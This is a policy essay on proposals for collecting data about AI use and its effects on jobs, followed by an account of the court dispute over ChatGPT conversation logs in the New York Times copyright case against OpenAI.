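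The AI DATA Act (S. 4742) would rely on surveys. According to Sen. Mark Kelly's office in *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (2026), the Census Bureau would have to ask businesses about AI adoption and its effects on their workers every quarter for ten years. The bureau would add the questions to the existing Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bill would also explicitly authorize three existing Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys and require a yearly report on AI and work.

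A third approach is to make employers report. Sen. Mark Warner's office, in *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), describes a bill that would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs related to AI. According to National Law Review, employers would include an industry code with each item, and the Department of Labor would publish the results within 60 days of the end of each quarter. That is a month before companies could submit the same quarter's data under S. 4476. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would place a similar duty on private employers. In late August, its supporters were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

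Employers know how many people they have laid off, but they have to judge whether AI was the cause. If a company loses a big client, buys a chatbot and closes a call centre, it could attribute the layoffs to either the lost client or the chatbot. It might prefer to give investors the chatbot as the reason but tell staff it was the lost client.

Surveys reach people whom AI companies cannot observe, above all those who don't use AI. They can also cover several AI services at once, including open-weight models that a business runs on its own machines, and record what happened after people used AI. A provider can count requests for business letters, but it doesn't know whether the customer then hired fewer clerks. The Census Bureau has asked how much time workers save with AI (CBS News, *How much time does AI save at work?*, 2026), whereas METR had to estimate savings from transcripts.

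Government statisticians also know how many people work in each occupation. The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* points out that the companies' studies show how AI use is distributed across occupations, but not which occupations use it most per worker. If two occupations each account for 10 per cent of use, but one has a million workers and the other five million, the average worker in the smaller occupation uses AI five times as much.

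But the existing surveys have serious weaknesses. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* finds that federal surveys often include only yes-or-no questions about AI and do not link the answers to what happens to a firm's workers. Palagashvili's Senate testimony made a similar point about business surveys. Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI’s Workforce Impacts* suggests adding three monthly questions to the survey of about 60,000 households used to calculate the unemployment rate. Researchers could then compare AI use and employment for the same people.

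About 18 per cent of US firms told the Census Bureau in December 2025 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to Brookings' *Counting AI*. Because the question is yes-or-no, that figure counts a firm where one person polishes emails with ChatGPT the same as one that has automated its insurance claims. The share also depends on whether firms are weighted by size. In 2018, fewer than 6 per cent of firms used AI regularly, but the share was 18 per cent when researchers weighted firms by their number of employees.

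### An index of how much AI businesses use

Brookings proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index. Surveys would show how many firms and workers use AI, and telemetry would show how much they use it. AI providers would convert their token counts into a common unit called Normalized Token Equivalents, add them up by industry and region, and send the government only the totals. Statisticians would combine these totals with survey results from the Census Bureau and the polling company Gallup, and update the index as new data arrived.

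A state government could then see, for example, that AI use was growing quickly in the state's law firms, and look for early effects on legal jobs. The data listed in S. 4476 would not be enough to build the index, because they include neither tokens nor industry codes.

The idea came from *The U.S. Needs A Generative AI Intensity Index* (New, Meyjes and Carson, 2025), a paper from the policy organisation SeedAI. The paper cites an estimate that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta accounted for about 86 per cent of business use, so a few companies could supply most of the data. Data on Meta's share, 9 percentage points of that total, would be harder to collect because other companies run its open-weight models on their own machines.

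### Why providers need common definitions

Suppose the staff of an insurance office use AI to write 10 letters and answer 40 quick questions. They send six messages for each letter and one message for each question. The table shows how two providers might count this work.

| | Provider A counts messages | Provider B counts conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 60 | 10 |
| Quick questions | 40 | 40 |
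| Total | 100 | 50 |
| Share of use that is writing | 60% | 20% |

If the office switched from A to B, official statistics would show its AI use falling by half and its writing share falling from 60 to 20 per cent, even though the staff were doing the same work. This could easily happen under S. 4476, which calls for data on "interactions" but doesn't define the word. OpenAI's published series already counts messages, while Anthropic's counts conversations.

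Token counts are comparable only if all providers count the same tokens. For the earlier question to the airline's chatbot, one provider could report only the 150 tokens in the answer, while another could include the input and reasoning and report 6,610, or 44 times as many.

Models also split text into tokens differently. Statisticians could correct for this by running the same sample of text through each model. If a thousand words came to 1,300 tokens on one model and 1,560 on another, they would divide the second model's counts by 1.2. No such simple conversion exists between a page of text and a video, so any exchange rate would be a matter of judgement.

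Resale creates another difficulty. The airline might buy its chatbot from a software company, which rents the model from a cloud company. If both suppliers report the tokens, the index counts them twice. If only the cloud company reports them, it may assign them to the software industry instead of air travel. New and colleagues want rules for who reports resold tokens and which industry they are assigned to. They and Brookings both propose that NIST develop the technical standards.

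Even a consistent token count can be a poor measure of the useful work AI does. New and colleagues warn of "token inflation", in which businesses use more tokens for the same work because tokens have become cheaper. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) describes a free-for-all in token use among technology workers, which some called "tokenmaxxing". The count can also fall for no economic reason, for example when a provider lowers a product's default reasoning level, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

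Tokens are therefore better for estimating the load on data centres than the effect on jobs. For the labour market, the number of people who use AI at work each week would be easier to interpret, and statisticians could add spending as a check. Spending is already measured in a common unit, but *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) notes that statistical agencies do not collect data on which AI services firms buy. Spending would also miss free services and AI features included in other software at no extra charge.

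### A test at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has already combined company data with official categories. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), published in August, groups occupations by how much of their work AI can assist with or complete. TechInformed reports that BLS used five outside sources, including three that estimated what AI could do in theory and two that used observed activity from Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft Copilot. BLS placed 206 occupations in the highest group, including web developers and customer service representatives.

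This is good evidence that a statistical agency can match AI companies' data to its own list of occupations, and BLS did it without S. 4476. But a ranking is much easier to produce than a regular index. If one company's figures are all double what they should be, the order of the occupations stays the same, but an index of total use would show that company's customers using twice as much AI as they do. BLS also needed the data only once, whereas a quarterly series could break if a company changed its categories or stopped supplying data.

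### Voluntary or compulsory supply

A voluntary scheme can start quickly, and support from four of the largest AI companies suggests that it might cover much of the market. But supporting a bill does not commit them to submitting data, and companies that do submit it could stop at any time. For example, one company might have 400 million interactions, half of them coding, while the others in the scheme have 600 million, 10 per cent of them coding. If that company left, the published share of coding would drop from 26 to 10 per cent without any change in how people worked. BLS could reduce this problem by comparing only companies that reported in both periods, but it would not know what was happening at the others.

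Companies could also choose to take part when the figures suited them. S. 4476 forbids federal agencies from drawing an "adverse inference" against a company that stays out. This keeps participation voluntary, but it also removes one of the few pressures to join.

Having to supply statistics would be a modest burden for the largest providers, which already sort conversations by subject. Their main extra cost would probably be staff to check the results. Congress could exempt small companies, as New York does in its RAISE Act. The Economic Census, which American businesses have to answer every five years, is a precedent for compulsory statistics.

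Confidentiality is a better argument for caution. Companies will be more willing to give honest figures if regulators cannot use them as evidence. Brookings recommends protections like those in Title 13, which requires the Census Bureau to keep businesses' answers confidential. S. 4476 hides companies' names in the published data, but it does not explicitly prohibit passing a submission to a regulator. Other laws on statistics may provide that protection, and the bill should say that they apply.

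Companies and the public must also trust the agency. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of BLS, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report. Companies might hesitate to send sensitive data to an agency under such pressure, and the public might wonder whether it would publish figures that embarrassed the government. BLS could reassure both by setting release dates in advance and publishing its methods, as it does for unemployment figures.

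New and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot run by the industry. That is sensible for now, because nobody has settled what counts as an interaction or who should report resold tokens, and without those definitions a compulsory scheme would produce many figures that nobody could compare. But Congress should set an end date for the pilot. After that, the largest providers should have to supply a few totals every quarter, including the number of business users in each industry, and BLS should have the power to check these totals against the companies' records.

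## ChatGPT logs as evidence in the New York Times lawsuit

In 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Under S. 4476, by contrast, the Department of Labor would never receive anyone's conversations.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT. The Daily News, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis have brought similar claims. The publishers want to show that ChatGPT copies their work in its answers, and the logs are the only direct record of how often it does.

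### The order to stop deleting

When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days. The publishers argued that OpenAI was destroying evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence in the case, ordered the company to start keeping all the output logs it would otherwise delete.

According to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), OpenAI objected that the few conversations it had destroyed could not matter much because it was already keeping tens of billions. This argument holds only if deleted chats resemble the rest, and someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely than most to delete the chat.

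The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business use of the API, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans. It had no effect on customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein, who reviews Wang's orders, left this one in place, Law360 reported.

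OpenAI's general duty to preserve new ChatGPT logs ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. A conversation that an American user deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist. In October 2025 OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the preserved logs.

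### How large a sample, and how much of it to hand over

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They picked the conversations from a list of metadata (details such as dates, without the text) that OpenAI supplied. The conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

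OpenAI had pointed to a standard formula for choosing a sample size, Cochran's formula:

n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

Here n is the number of conversations, p the share that have the feature being measured, e the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The publishers had estimated that between 1 and 6 conversations in 100,000 were related to their works. At the lower figure, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 such conversations, enough to estimate their share to within about 14 per cent of its value. A sample of 120 million would reduce the margin to about 6 per cent but require roughly six times the processing. Twenty million was enough to estimate the overall rate, but the sample could contain almost no conversations related to a small publisher's works.

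The two sides then disagreed about who could read the sample. OpenAI (2025) proposed to search it for passages from the publishers' works and hand over only the matches, which the publishers estimated at about 200 to 1,200 conversations. Automatic classifiers would show what people used ChatGPT for in the remaining conversations, which nobody outside the company would read.

News Plaintiffs (2025), as the publishers call themselves in court, argued that the other conversations were relevant. They cited OpenAI's research, which they took to suggest that 14 to 24 per cent of users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes. When ChatGPT explains the news in its own words, a search for copied passages finds nothing, but the user may have skipped a visit to a newspaper's site. OpenAI replies that nobody owns facts. A judge can settle that legal question without 20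 million chats, but finding out how often ChatGPT restates the news this way requires examining chats that contain no exact matches.

OpenAI argued on privacy grounds that the users had no part in the case and no chance to object. It also pointed out that the court had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models, over which the newspaper had claimed journalists' privilege. The comparison is awkward for the Times, although American law gives journalists some protection for their sources and has no equivalent for ChatGPT users as a group.

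In *Order*, Wang ruled for the publishers on 7 November 2025. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifiers and the court's existing confidentiality order were inadequate. She also cited a music publishers' case in which Anthropic had to produce a sample of five million records. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily. In December Wang refused to reconsider. She found all 20 million conversations relevant because those with copied text could support the publishers' claims and the others could support OpenAI's defence.

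Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026 and rejected the proposal to search first, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. National Law Review lists three safeguards that Stein relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifiers, and the confidentiality order. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped telephone calls, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy claim than the callers because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

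The confidentiality order limits who may read the chats. If OpenAI marks them for attorneys' eyes only, the Times's reporters and editors cannot see them. The publishers' lawyers and experts work through a secure remote connection. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop them from copying or printing anything not directly relevant.

### Nineteen billion redactions

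OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, while its appeal was pending. It had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. Wang called the sample "unusable". OpenAI supplied a more readable version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complain that even this version hides some of their own names and web addresses. A tool that removes names can easily remove "The New York Times", so a search for the newspaper's articles misses some of them.

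In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court in July to punish OpenAI. They allege that the company deleted billions of conversations and replaced about 10 per cent of the ones they had chosen for the sample. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not readily search its logs, although it already had search tools and a set of 78 million de-identified chats. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson calling the allegations "blatantly false". As of early December, news reports had mentioned no ruling on the request.

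OpenAI had fought to keep most of the sample from the publishers, but by then it had become some of the company's best evidence. The publishers, who had fought to get it, now wanted the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on it. OpenAI (2026) told the court in September that its expert had found only 24 conversations with word-for-word copying. The table gives the rates that OpenAI attributes to each side's experts, and the last column converts them into numbers of conversations.

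| Whose expert | Rate of word-for-word copying | Equivalent in 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 |
| The Times and Daily News | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

A count of 0.4 conversations is impossible, so The Intercept's expert must have searched a larger set or counted something other than conversations. The rates may not be directly comparable.

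The replaced conversations probably don't change the main result. If 2 million of the conversations originally chosen are missing and copying was ten times as common in them, the count would roughly double to about 46, which is still only about two in a million. The replacements could matter more for studying conversations in which ChatGPT fetched a news article from the web to write its answer. The publishers say the replacements left too few of these, and a count of word-for-word copies is little evidence about them.

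A tiny rate can also mean a large number of conversations. If ChatGPT users had 20 billion conversations in the period, a rate of 24 in 20 million would be about 24,000 conversations.

Both sides have asked the judge to decide parts of the case without a trial. OpenAI filed its answer to the publishers' request on 23 October (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The parties were still waiting for a ruling in early November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). The Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, so few researchers or small newspapers could afford to obtain data by suing.

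### What is left after the names are gone

OpenAI told the court that its software removes names, contact details and identifying numbers but is not designed to remove private facts that don't directly identify anyone, such as an illness or a trading strategy. Enough of those facts together can still identify someone.

Suppose the baker with the late rent has a long conversation with ChatGPT, and the software deletes every name except that of the county, which has 500,000 residents. If one resident in 1,000 is a baker, 500 people fit. If a tenth of them rent their own shop, 50 remain. The baker also mentions twins, which might apply to one in 30, and a recent hip operation, which might apply to one in 100. The expected number of other people who match is then far below one. The risk of identification depends heavily on the length of the conversation, since a single request for a bread recipe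 would have revealed almost nothing.

OpenAI's brief cites a 2006 incident in which the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them.

AI has made this kind of detective work much easier. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* examined 24 of Anthropic's published interviews with scientists. It used ordinary AI models with web search to look for the research each scientist described, and linked six of the interviews to particular publications and so to their authors. When a paper had several authors, this did not always identify the speaker. Even if the 24 were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 47 per cent. Scientists are also unusually easy to find because they publish their work. A stranger with a search engine would probably identify a smaller share of bakers, but a landlord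 could recognise a baker who rents from them without searching.

Random sampling gives ChatGPT users some protection, as it does with Clio. If the sample held one conversation in 1,000, even someone with 500 conversations would rarely have two in it that a reader could combine. The confidentiality order matters more because it forbids the people who see the chats from misusing them, though it doesn't protect users if someone steals the files.

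### Keeping less, or showing less

Stein's reasoning covers conversations that OpenAI "retains in the normal course of its business". A log that a provider keeps to look for faults or misuse would fit that description. Once the log exists, police can seek it with a warrant and an intruder can try to steal it. Each of the four available remedies would hide something from whoever monitors the service.

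Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would not collect all this data. Deleting logs early leaves less data to steal or demand in court, but a court can suspend deletion, as it did in the 2025 order. Customers with a zero-retention agreement were better protected because OpenAI had stored nothing that a court could order it to keep.

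Deleting logs after 30 days makes it impossible to fully trace faults that take longer to notice. In the earlier example of the biased hiring tool, staff noticed the pattern two months after the update that caused it. With 30-day logs, the first month's records would have been gone, and nobody could have listed all the applicants to reconsider. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would prevent this.

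A provider could store only totals. It would compare each answer with a list of articles as ChatGPT writes it, add any match to a count and discard the text, so a thief could steal only the totals. But someone would have to decide in advance what to count, and nobody could check the count afterwards. The longest copied passages that OpenAI's brief mentions are 29 and 43 words long. A reader would need the conversation to tell whether such a passage came from the model's memory or the user had pasted it in.

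The law could give users a privilege to keep their chats out of court, as it does for what they tell a lawyer. The provider could still store the logs and monitor its service, so the privilege would not protect the logs from intruders. It would mainly stop litigants from obtaining them, and also regulators unless the law made an exception. With such a privilege in this case, the publishers could not have measured copying, and OpenAI could not have used the sample to show that copying was rare, unless millions of users had agreed.

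**Taking the analysis to the data.** OpenAI's plan to search the conversations first would have exposed perhaps a thousand of them instead of 20 million. This approach is the best of the four for a narrow question, but outsiders would learn only what they thought to search for, and they would depend on the provider's help. The publishers had already tried it with OpenAI's training data, on machines that OpenAI controlled. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said that OpenAI's engineers later erased their programs and search results. OpenAI says that a change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive and that no data was lost. OpenAI also told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs.

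An outsider would also need to know how much a search had missed, which reading a few chats at random would not show. If the search missed 24 copies, as many as it found, someone who read 10,000 of the remaining conversations would have only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. A court could instead have an independent expert add 200 test conversations to the logs, 100 with exact passages from articles and 100 with close paraphrases. If the search found 98 of the exact passages and 15 of the paraphrases, the judge could trust it to count exact copies but not to measure how often ChatGPT paraphrases articles.
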